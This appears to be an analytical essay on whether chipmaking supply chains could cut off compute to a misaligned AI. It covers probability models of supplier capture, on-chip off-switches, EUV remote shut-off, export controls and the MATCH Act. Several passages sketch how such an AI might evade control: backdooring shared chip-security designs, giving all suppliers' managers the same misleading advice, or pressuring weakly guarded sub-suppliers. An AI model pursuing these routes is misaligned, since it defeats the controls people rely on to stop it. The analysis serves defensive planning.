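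The AI can also choose where to attack. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 proposed ways of monitoring or restricting AI through its chips and considered how attackers of different strength might defeat them. Even a state with a specialised laboratory could not realistically alter thousands of chips one by one, so the more serious danger was a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication, which would spread through an entire production run. Ansari was considering hostile states, but an AI that helped to design the chips would have the same opportunity.

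An AI that corrupts any one of these three stages corrupts the finished chip. With one firm at each stage and $p = 0.3$, all three stages stay clean 34 percent of the time. With three firms at each stage, every stage has at least one clean firm 92 percent of the time. Buyers would still have to find out which firms were clean. If they couldn't, they could at least split their orders so that one flaw would not reach all their machines.

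Copies of the same part don't provide this protection. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which could stop the chip if nobody renewed its licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Someone attacking a finished chip would have to defeat the blocks separately. But the blocks would all share one design, so a flaw in it would be in every block on every chip.

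The same arithmetic applies to exclusive supply. To shut everyone else out, the AI needs all the firms at only one step, because wafers and memory are no use to a rival who cannot get them packaged. If $p$ is again 30 percent, its chance is 30 percent at a step with one firm and 2.7 percent at a step with three. The true $p$ should be lower than for continued supply, since exclusive supply is hard to hide and a government could order the firm to sell. The AI would also need supplies from the other steps, but if nobody suspected it, those firms would keep selling to it.

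| What the AI wants | Which firms it needs | One firm per step | Three firms per step | Whom few suppliers favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued supply despite a refusal | One at each of five steps | 0.24% | 12% | People |
| Some corrupted chips | Any one at a given step | 30% | 66% | People |
| Corrupted chips and no clean source | All at a given step | 30% | 2.7% | The AI |
| Exclusive supply | All at a given step | 30% | 2.7% | The AI |

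Governments could use different structures for different parts of the industry. They could leave the servicing of EUV machines with one firm, where a refusal to provide service is most likely to hold, and still pay two or more separate teams to design and check the stop mechanisms in chips. They would still be exposed to the risk of having ASML as the only supplier. But chipmakers already own many EUV machines, so a captured ASML could reduce their output only gradually.

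### Causes that affect several firms at once

The figure of 0.24 percent depends on five firms making five separate decisions. Suppose instead that there is a probability $c$ that one cause delivers every step at once. The AI's chance becomes

$$c + (1-c)P$$

With $c = 0.05$, the AI's chance rises from 0.24 to 5.2 percent with one firm per step, and from 12 to 17 percent with three. The advantage of having few suppliers shrinks from fiftyfold to about threefold. With one firm per step, nearly all of the AI's chance comes from the common cause, so reducing $c$ would help people more than any change at an individual supplier.

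Firms' decisions can also be correlated without anyone controlling them all. Suppose that half the time governments enforce the refusal so strictly that no firm breaks it, and half the time so weakly that each firm breaks it with probability 0.6. Each firm still supplies the AI 30 percent of the time. But the AI's chance of success is now 3.9 percent with one firm per step and 36 percent with three, because weak enforcement affects every step at once.

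No single government could deliver every step today, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States each have power over different suppliers. The United States can stop many of these firms from doing work but has less power to make them do it. ORF Middle East, the regional branch of an Indian think tank, calls American influence over Dutch exports a "regulatory veto", but a veto would not let the United States send ASML's engineers to a factory that the Dutch government has told them to leave. So an AI that captured the American government would remove one source of refusal, probably the most important, but several others would remain, at least for a while. They might not last long, because Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and its government would find it hard to defy an American president who insisted on deliveries.

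An AI model used by every supplier would be a different kind of common cause. Managers at five firms might each ask an AI system whether a government order covered a particular customer. If all five systems were copies of the misaligned AI, they could all give the same plausible reason why it didn't, and managers who compared notes would be reassured by the agreement. Using models from different developers would help, unless those models shared the same faults. A supplier could also require a person to decide without AI advice, which would add little work because such decisions are rare.

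Common causes can also help people. A disaster visible to everyone would lower every firm's $p$ at the same time and probably raise $r$.

### Whether a sole supplier is easier to guard

With a sole supplier, governments and the AI can both concentrate their efforts on one firm. Economists often model contests of this kind by letting the chance of success depend on each side's share of the total effort:

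$$p = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

$a$ is the AI's effort against a firm and $d$ is the effort put into defending it. A $p$ of 0.3 means the AI puts in three units of effort for every seven put into defence. If one firm replaced three and both sides moved all their effort to it, $a$ and $d$ would both triple and $p$ would stay at 0.3.

The outcome changes if only one side reacts. If the AI tripled its effort and nobody added any protection, $p$ would rise to 9/16, or 0.56, still below the break-even of 0.66. The AI's chance of continued supply would be 5.6 percent, less than half the 12 percent it has with three firms per step. Even if defenders added no protection, the AI would need about four and a half times its original effort for concentration to help it. For corrupted chips and exclusive supply, however, tripling the effort would raise the AI's chance of success from an already bad 30 percent to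 56 percent.

To make a refusal hold, defenders need only one step that the AI cannot win over. If guards, audits and staff checks cut $p$ at ASML to 1 percent, the AI's chance of continued supply would be at most 1 percent, even if every other firm gave in. This assumes that no common cause can get round those protections, and that the refusal lasts long enough for the machines to need ASML's help. To prevent exclusive supply, however, defenders have to guard every step with few firms, because the AI can pick the weakest. Governments already pay attention to famous firms such as ASML and TSMC, but a maker of mask blanks or mirrors is less likely to have that protection.

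### How far production is spreading

New plants will change these odds slowly, because most of them belong to TSMC. A TSMC plant in Arizona adds a site but no new firm, so $k$ stays the same.

TSMC's Arizona project is due to include ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre at a cost of $265 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). At the groundbreaking for the fifth factory on 4 December, President Trump put the total at $365 billion and said the factory would make the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips. TSMC replied that the total was still $265 billion, and it has given no date for making those chips in Arizona, as Taiwan People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局* reported.

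Only the first of TSMC's Arizona factories is producing in volume. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). The second Arizona factory will start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than TSMC had planned, and a second factory in Japan should follow in 2028, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

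Most of TSMC's expansion is still in Taiwan. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that nearly 20 factories were under way, including 13 for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus*. Annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips, which entered volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2025, should more than double in 2027. TSMC is not yet committed to building its proposed factory in Texas. That factory would not make 2-nanometre chips until 2031, about three years after TSMC expects to have moved on to the next full generation. Taiwan has also debated limits on how advanced TSMC's foreign factories may be.

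Cost is another reason for TSMC to keep most of its work in Taiwan, though not a decisive one. TSMC (2026) told investors in July that its foreign factories were reducing its profit margin. Its gross margin that quarter was still 67.7 percent, so it can afford to build abroad if customers or governments insist.

| Plant | Process | Volume production | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 2 nm | Since the fourth quarter of 2025 | Current leader |
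| TSMC, first Arizona factory | 4 nm | Since the fourth quarter of 2024 | Current leader |
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 | Current leader |
| TSMC, second Japanese factory | 3 nm | 2028 | Current leader |
| TSMC, third Arizona factory | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | By the end of the decade | Current leader |
| TSMC, Texas (proposed) | 2 nm or better | 2031 | Current leader |
| Samsung, first Taylor factory | 2 nm | 2027 | Existing rival |
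| Samsung, second Taylor factory | 2 nm | 2030 | Existing rival |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | Some chips by March 2028, others a year later or more | New entrant |

Samsung is the rival most likely to take orders away from TSMC. Its first factory in Taylor, Texas, was due to open in 2024 but is about two years late, with trial production expected in the second half of December 2026, according to World Journal's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工*. The second Taylor factory will be about one and a half times the size of the first. Tesla has signed a contract for about $16.5 billion of Samsung chips. Samsung said in July that demand for its advanced processes was growing faster than its capacity, according to 서, in *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*. It therefore has few free production lines for a customer who wants to leave TSMC.

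Intel also makes leading-edge chips, which leaves Rapidus as the only entirely new entrant among these firms. The company started in 2022 and has $15 billion in Japanese state backing. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Rapidus had missed its summer 2026 target for producing working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Single transistors had worked a year earlier, but an SRAM cell needs six of them, and a processor can contain hundreds of millions of cells. On 3 December, Rapidus postponed some of its chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, blaming customers' rising technical demands, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*.

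Customers have their own reasons to stay with TSMC. Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) quotes an executive at one potential customer, who told Reuters that the company could not move everything to Rapidus because "If it didn't work out, we couldn't go back to TSMC". An analyst in the same article expected TSMC to keep most of the market but thought many smaller buyers could not get capacity from it. Rapidus could stay in business for years by serving those buyers without becoming a real alternative for AI chip makers.

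A new foundry also depends on some of the same suppliers as the old ones. Rapidus prints its chips with ASML's EUV machines and has brought in the design software firm Synopsys to help its customers. Even if Samsung, Intel and TSMC became fully interchangeable, the AI's chance in the mixed supply chain above would rise only from 2 percent to about 4.3 percent, because ASML would remain a sole supplier.

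Outside China's project, nobody is close to selling a rival EUV machine. ORF Middle East proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India develop one together. Japan would contribute materials, South Korea factories for testing, the Emirates money and India engineers, but ORF doesn't say who would make the mirrors or the light source. Substrate, an American start-up, announced in October 2025 that it was developing a machine that prints with X-rays and hoped to produce chips around 2028. Another American start-up, xLight, is working on a more powerful EUV light source to replace the laser and tin droplets. That would remove one bottleneck, but chipmakers would still need the rest of a machine like ASML's, so they wouldn't gain a second supplier.

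### How long monitoring can rely on concentration

Ansari argues that governments have limited time to use this concentration, because they can make chip companies build monitoring into new designs only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. China is trying to end its dependence on these companies. The controls that an international treaty would need most, such as counters that measure a chip's total computation and off-switches in the hardware, don't yet exist in usable form.

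The timetable for on-chip controls is tight. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari rounds to "6 to 8+". The window closes around 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic case and around 2036 in the optimistic one. If work had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the fastest programme would have finished late in 2031. The slowest would have finished in 2034, too late in the pessimistic case but two years early in the optimistic one.

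The closing dates are judgements rather than calculations, and the record of new plants suggests that the later one is more realistic for allied countries. Nearly all the factories in the table belong to TSMC or Samsung, and all of them are in Taiwan, the United States or Japan. A government trying to monitor production would have more sites to inspect but few new companies to deal with. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and even twice that number would be manageable for inspectors. The window would close much sooner if a supplier outside the coalition began selling competitive chips in large numbers.

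The four years allowed for new chips to spread may also be too long. If the installed stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, chips less than two years old would make up eight-ninths of the total, so selling new chips with the controls would quickly raise the share of chips that have them. The remaining ninth would still amount to millions of chips, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to look for them.

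Ansari also expects new training methods to shorten the window. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet links. One project synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. Inspectors who look for large clusters could miss this kind of training. But it still needs chips, so it weakens inspectors' ability to find an AI's computers much more than suppliers' ability to refuse to provide new ones.

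Time is short, and the quickest way to get an off-switch into most new accelerators would be for every company to adopt one finished design. But this would give an AI a single point of failure to attack, which is what makes corrupted chips most dangerous. Two independent designs would be safer but would take more engineers and probably more time.

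## What export controls show about refusing supply

Governments' past behavior is some evidence of whether they would order suppliers to refuse a misaligned AI and keep the order in place. The closest case is the attempt by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. It has lasted seven years and involves several of the firms that would have to refuse to supply an AI.

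### How an AI differs from a state as the target

Officials enforcing export controls on China can list its chipmakers by name and check what is shipped there. A misaligned AI would more likely run in data centres owned by American companies, on legally bought chips, and officials might disagree about whether it was misaligned. To cut it off, governments would have to refuse supply to their own firms.

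A government would probably find it harder to order suppliers to refuse an AI than to order the controls on China. American politicians of both parties support those controls partly because they protect an American lead, whereas refusing an AI would hurt the companies that hold the lead. But China can buy chipmaking machines years ahead of a ban, pay for a domestic chip industry and withhold minerals from other countries. An AI could not easily do these things without the help of a government or a very large company.

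The controls on China are therefore better evidence about how suppliers and allied governments behave than about how an AI would respond.

### From EUV to DUV

In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American technology for the US government to block the sale directly, so Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

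Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. They spent more than $13 billion on these machines between 2024 and early 2026, based on figures in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

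The Dutch government began requiring licences for the newest DUV lithography machines in September 2023. A month later the United States restricted two older models, citing the American parts in them. tportal reported in *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* that Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and that ASML struggled to get licences from two governments at once. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for both models and copied the American wording into its own rules.

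| Machines | Restricted since | Government that acted |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 2019 | Netherlands, after American pressure |
| Newest DUV models | September 2023 | Netherlands, after an agreement with the United States and Japan |
| Two older DUV models (1970i and 1980i) | October 2023 | United States, then the Netherlands from September 2024 |
| All immersion DUV models, which print through a film of water to get finer lines | Not yet | United States, if the MATCH Act passes |

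Each step in the export controls left other models of machine on sale. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more, which would mean that more than half of them arrived after the Dutch began restricting DUV.

Export controls have made China's chips more expensive, but its chipmakers still produce them. SMIC uses DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders say about 40 percent of its chips are usable, compared with the usual 80, so SMIC needs about twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and each wafer needs extra exposures. CXMT, the memory maker, started mass production of a newer generation of DRAM in September 2026 without EUV, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng"*. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers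 cannot shrink their circuits further with the tools they have. That limit would matter much less to an AI that only needed more chips of the kind it already used than to a company competing with TSMC.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced a bill to close the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, originally gave officials 60 days to list the machines that China could not make in large numbers and at comparable quality. The list had to include every immersion DUV machine. Allies that make such machines, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, had 150 days from the bill's enactment to adopt equivalent controls. Officials could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.

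If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's exports. The bill would extend those controls to foreign products that contain any controlled American content, or chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips, so very little chipmaking equipment would fall outside the controls.

The original bill also required a licence for all servicing at the listed Chinese factories and required officials to deny it. Its definition of servicing covered calibration, repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance. Foreign companies' existing factories in China were exempt. The whole law would expire after five years. A similar time limit would weaken a refusal aimed at an AI that could wait for it to end.

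Freifeld reported for Reuters that by mid-April the bill's sponsor had a weaker draft, which still required licences for servicing but no longer directed officials to deny them. The House and Senate then worked on separate versions. Congress had stalled on similar chip bills for more than a year before a scandal at Nvidia united lawmakers behind them.

The Dutch lobbied against the bill all summer. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying in June that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands "must happen on a voluntary basis". In November the government formally rejected the bill. Its foreign ministry called the provisions that reach into other countries "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Later that month, Sjoerdsma told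 parliament that if the bill passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union (EU), according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The dispute is mostly about who decides on export controls. On 19 November, the EU extended its controls to more advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including four types of equipment associated with EUV, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. Eleven days later, its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that controls between allies must be agreed rather than imposed, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*.

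By early December, congressional leaders had approved attaching the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final version. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the latest terms require ASML and other toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines but do not ban servicing outright. So even if the bill becomes law, officials would have to decide licence by licence whether to withdraw servicing. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

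### What happens to a machine without its maker

If the engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, left a factory, its own staff would do what maintenance they could. Yields would probably fall first, because misaligned layers ruin chips without stopping the machine. Machines would then stop working one at a time as parts failed. Owners could repair some with parts from idle machines, but the parts that wear out fastest would be worn on all of them.

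Chinese factories may be more vulnerable than most to a refusal of supply. Exposing one layer several times works each machine harder, and small errors add up with every exposure. VietTimes reports that China makes about five DUV machines a year, far too few to replace a fleet of more than 300.

Supporters of a cut-off expect quick results. IO+ writes that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, estimates that Huawei's existing fleet could be obsolete within a few years. These claims describe different outcomes. There is sound reason to expect a decline, but the dates are closer to guesses, because none comes with failure rates, figures for the parts in stock or an example of a factory that lost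 servicing.

US export controls on China are a partial test of what happens when suppliers refuse to serve a chipmaker. In October 2022 the United States barred American companies and citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the memory maker YMTC within days. YMTC kept operating, and a year later analysts found one of the most advanced memory chips then on sale in one of its products. But ASML could still service YMTC's lithography machines with staff who were not American, and Chinese toolmakers could replace some of the American equipment. YMTC's survival is therefore a reason to doubt confident predictions of collapse, but it doesn't show how a factory would fare without ASML.

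@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in lithography, argued the contrary in *Lithography War* on 23 November 2026. The engineer argues that a servicing ban would give a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, about 350 immersion machines worth more than $25 billion to repair and take apart as it liked. The machines also generate data that the factories running them cannot see, and ASML uses it to improve each new model. With that data, Aishengna could learn to build the machines that export controls keep from China. Hindustan Times adds that Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff.

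@lithos_graphein also argues against hurrying. Chipmakers hesitate to put an unfamiliar lithography machine into an advanced factory, and even Nikon cannot get its immersion machines into these factories, though @lithos_graphein considers them as good as ASML's. Letting China keep buying some ASML machines would therefore keep Chinese competitors' machines out of Chinese factories, while the chips made with the ASML machines slowly became obsolete.

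This analysis gives much more detailed reasoning than the claim of 12 to 18 months, and its author appears to know the machines well, but it is still a prediction and has gaps. China already owns the machines and could have taken one apart at any time, so the real gain would have to come from the data and the staff. If the factories cannot read the data now, Aishengna would have to find a way to read it, possibly after ASML had locked or erased what it could. Engineers also can't learn how to polish a mirror just by having a finished one.

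Both sides could be right at different times. Yields might fall for a year or two while Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines, and then recover. If so, a government can usefully withdraw servicing only once, when a year or two of reduced output would matter more than the long-term loss of control.

That might be the situation with a misaligned AI. The machines would also be different, because the newest AI chips need EUV machines, which depend on ASML much more than DUV machines do. But a capable AI could help a factory's staff diagnose faults and adjust the machines, which may shorten the period of reduced output. Nobody has tested how much this would help without genuine spare parts.

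### Switching EUV machines off from a distance

A faster way to stop a factory might already exist. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The report, which the Taipei Times reprinted, relies entirely on anonymous sources. Two described American officials' worries about an attack on Taiwan. Two others said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines off remotely, and that the Dutch had run simulations of an invasion.

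ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three American government bodies did not respond. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar in an earlier CNN interview, when he said an invader would find the company's factories "non-operable". He was referring to the factories' dependence on outside help as much as to any off switch.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the shut-off exists, how it works, who may use it, whether anyone has tried it on a working factory or whether ASML could reverse it. The closest to confirmation is a document that ASML circulated in Washington in 2026. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML said in it that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its EUV machines. ASML therefore seems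 to have a permanent connection to the machines, but this doesn't show that it can stop them.

Someone at ASML would have to send the command to stop the machines remotely, presumably with the Dutch government's approval. TSMC may have its own method, but Bloomberg's sources did not describe it. In an invasion, ASML, TSMC and both governments would all want the machines to stop. If the target were an AI that ran on TSMC's chips, TSMC might well object to stopping the machines, because it would still own a profitable factory. It could try to disconnect them from ASML's network before any command arrived. ASML would notice, but it would then have to withhold parts instead, which Bloomberg's sources said would stop the machines quickly anyway.

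The reported shut-off applies only to EUV machines, so it would not affect the DUV machines in China. Using it would also stop production for all of a factory's customers at once. A government might accept that in a war but would hesitate to do it because of an AI whose intentions experts still disputed.

### Leaks and Chinese substitutes

Refusing to sell EUV machines to China has probably worked as intended, in that none is known to be running in the country. But in the spring of 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. It added that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

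ASML's document lists 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that it has decommissioned, none of them in China. Customers cannot move a machine without ASML's help, according to the company. The officials, who spoke anonymously, said they had evidence that ASML had sent transport equipment and other EUV-related components to China. They refused to show the evidence and did not claim to have proof that a complete machine was in China.

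It seems unlikely that a whole machine is in secret use, because somebody would have had to move, install and maintain it without ASML's knowledge. Components from a decommissioned machine would be much easier to hide and could help engineers trying to build their own machine, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

Export controls on chips are far easier to evade than controls on lithography machines. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December about chips that had reached China despite the controls. The defence package also includes the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, and Nvidia has said that customers outside the United States who rent out its chips must install its tracking software. In November the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from using large clusters of chips abroad over the internet. Remote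 access of this kind would suit a misaligned AI best, since it could use chips for months without owning any or moving anything across a border.

China is also trying to make the chipmaking equipment it cannot buy. Its EUV prototype in Shenzhen was still in testing in late 2026 and not yet producing chips commercially, according to kdwalmsley's *Chip Wars Update*, a blog sympathetic to China's efforts. The blog reports that analysts now expect mass production around 2030, two years after the official target for working chips. It also describes EUV equipment that a Shanghai company showed at an exhibition, with 90 percent of the parts from domestic suppliers, but that equipment may be far from ready for factory use.

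If the 2030 date is right, the 2019 refusal will have held for about eleven years, which is a long time in AI. A rival starting from nothing might need about that long anyway, which suggests that the ban did not speed China up much.

Chinese firms have made more progress with other tools. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But one leading Chinese DUV machine had no confirmed use in production as of spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. ASML's chief executive says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese toolmakers gained much of their share after controls tightened, which fits his claim.

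### China's pressure on a supplier to ASML

A state can respond to a refusal of supply by refusing supply itself. On 23 July 2026 the EU sanctioned 14 firms from mainland China and Hong Kong that it accused of helping Russia's war effort. The next day China put 14 European firms on its export-control list. One was Sindlhauser Materials, a small German coatings company that is part of ASML's supply chain and relies almost entirely on Chinese rare earths and other minerals.

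The notice barred Chinese exporters from selling these firms dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. It also barred organisations and individuals abroad from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to them, and ordered current deliveries to stop at once (陈, 2026, *China fügt 14 EU-Unternehmen zu Exportkontrollliste hinzu*). Sindlhauser therefore could not simply buy the same minerals through a distributor in another country.

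The German and Bavarian governments helped Sindlhauser look for other suppliers and recycle material it already had. By October it still risked going out of business within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. European officials believed that Beijing had spent a year and a half collecting information on Western supply chains and had chosen Sindlhauser to put pressure on ASML.

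The EU then offered to lift its restrictions on one Chinese company if China removed Sindlhauser from its list. The EU would act first, and every member state had to agree. On 26 November it lifted its restrictions on the Yusha Group, apparently the company in question. China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision and said it was reviewing applications from European firms that wanted to come off its list, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026). Four months after listing Sindlhauser, China had not yet announced a concession in return.

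The EU had already given way once that year. In April it sanctioned Yangjie, a Chinese maker of chips used in cars. European carmakers warned that their supplies would run out within weeks, and by May the European Commission was preparing to propose a temporary exemption, according to Global Times' *EU reportedly proposes temporary lift of ban on Chinese chipmaker*, based on a Bloomberg report.

Neither sanction concerned lithography, but China's response still reached ASML's supply chain. A government could use the same means to punish the Dutch for withdrawing servicing, and RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* warns that the Netherlands is vulnerable to such retaliation. China has also adopted rules that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

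An AI has no minerals to withhold, but it could find a firm like Sindlhauser, perhaps faster than Beijing did, and it might persuade a government to apply the pressure. The controls also show that ASML, though a sole supplier itself, depends on many smaller firms that nobody guards. Governments planning to refuse supply would have to protect those firms too.

### Speed, unity and cost

How quickly governments refuse supply depends mostly on how many of them have to agree.

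| Refusal | Who had to act | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| American engineers leave YMTC, 2022 | United States | Days |
| China cuts off Sindlhauser, 2026 | China | One day after the EU's sanctions |
| The Dutch adopt American limits on two DUV models | United States and Netherlands | 11 months |
| MATCH Act | United States, then the Netherlands and Japan | Eight months without becoming law, then up to 240 days for allies |

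Suppose the MATCH Act became law at the end of 2026 and American officials refused every servicing licence once the allies' deadline passed, between the end of May and late August 2027. If yields then fell within 12 to 18 months, as IO+ claims, the effect would appear between the middle of 2028 and early 2029. At 2025's rate of growth, the world's stock of AI chips would by the middle of 2028 be about five times its size at the end of 2026 ($3^{1.5} \approx 5.2$). The bill acknowledges that China might use a delay to stockpile machines. According to IO+, CXMT and YMTC already have enough machines for three years of expansion.

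Officials could move much faster in an emergency. The first two cases show that a government with legal power over the suppliers can act almost overnight. But officials would need to agree beforehand on who gives the order and what it covers. Bargaining between allies has been the slow part, and a misaligned AI would benefit from every month of delay.

Countries need less cooperation to refuse supply when one step in chipmaking has a sole supplier. The Netherlands alone could stop sales of EUV machines to anyone. For immersion DUV machines, Japan would have to refuse as well, because Nikon also sells them. A country that acts alone bears all the losses and any retaliation, so the Dutch have good reasons to want partners, but also to resent a partner that gives them orders. Sjoerdsma complained that the United States was demanding tighter controls from its allies while it still allowed some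 advanced AI chips to go to China.

Governments can also trade away a refusal to supply. In 2025 President Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended export controls to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies, and he later allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Amuse on X regards this flexibility as a strength, because a president who can relax a control can get something for it. The same flexibility would be a weakness in a refusal meant to hold against a misaligned AI, whose users could offer governments a great deal for an exemption.

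Export controls are costly for suppliers. China was expected to provide about 20 percent of ASML's revenue in 2026, down from a third in 2025. ASML's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. That servicing brings in only $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, far less than 15 percent of ASML's sales, so the estimate presumably assumes that customers would also stop buying machines that nobody could maintain.

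Refusing to supply China with chipmaking tools would also hurt other industries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Losing tools or servicing would reduce output at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC and raise memory prices worldwide, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Governments have not yet accepted these costs, even to slow a rival that many of them regard as a threat.

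ASML could bear the earlier controls fairly easily because customers elsewhere wanted the machines that China could not have. Similarly, if governments refused supply to a single AI developer, other developers would buy the chips it would have bought. But if governments had to refuse all AI developers, TSMC and ASML would have no other customers of that size, and the governments that tax them would lose revenue.

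## What thefts, intrusions and AI agents show about compromising suppliers

China pressured Sindlhauser openly. Thieves and hackers have also attacked chip suppliers in secret, and the known cases give some idea of how hard it would be for a misaligned AI to compromise one. Some intruders gained knowledge, such as the files that describe a manufacturing process. Others caused disruption by stopping production. A few outsiders gained control, so the firm kept working but did what they wanted. An AI would need control to capture a supplier. Knowledge and disruption might help it gain control, but neither maintains the supply of chips.

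### Insiders who took knowledge

In the best-documented theft at TSMC, former engineer Chen Li-ming obtained confidential files after he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which sells machines to TSMC. Between August 2023 and June 2025 he persuaded three former colleagues to give him files on the 2-nanometre process and on the 1.4-nanometre process planned to follow it, 聯合新聞網 reported. He wanted Tokyo Electron to improve its etching machines so that TSMC would approve them for mass production.

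TSMC said in August 2025 that it had noticed the unauthorised activity during routine monitoring, according to TRT World's *Taiwan chip giant cracks down on potential trade secret breach* (2025). In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and the three engineers to six, three and two years. They were the first people convicted under a 2022 law that protects Taiwan's core technologies, as Bruyas (2026) noted in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*. The court also fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary NT$150 million (about $5 million), but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same amount to TSMC and the treasury.

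On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals from Chen and the engineer sentenced to six years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached anyone else. A manager there had deleted some of the files, and 聯合新聞網 later reported that her ten-month suspended sentence was also final.

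Chen's scheme lasted nearly two years and gained him only knowledge. He wanted to use it to influence what TSMC bought, by offering machines that fitted its process better than a competitor's. An AI that learned a chipmaker's problems in the same detail could win its business by honest or dishonest means, and the chipmaker would have no reason to object to the honest ones.

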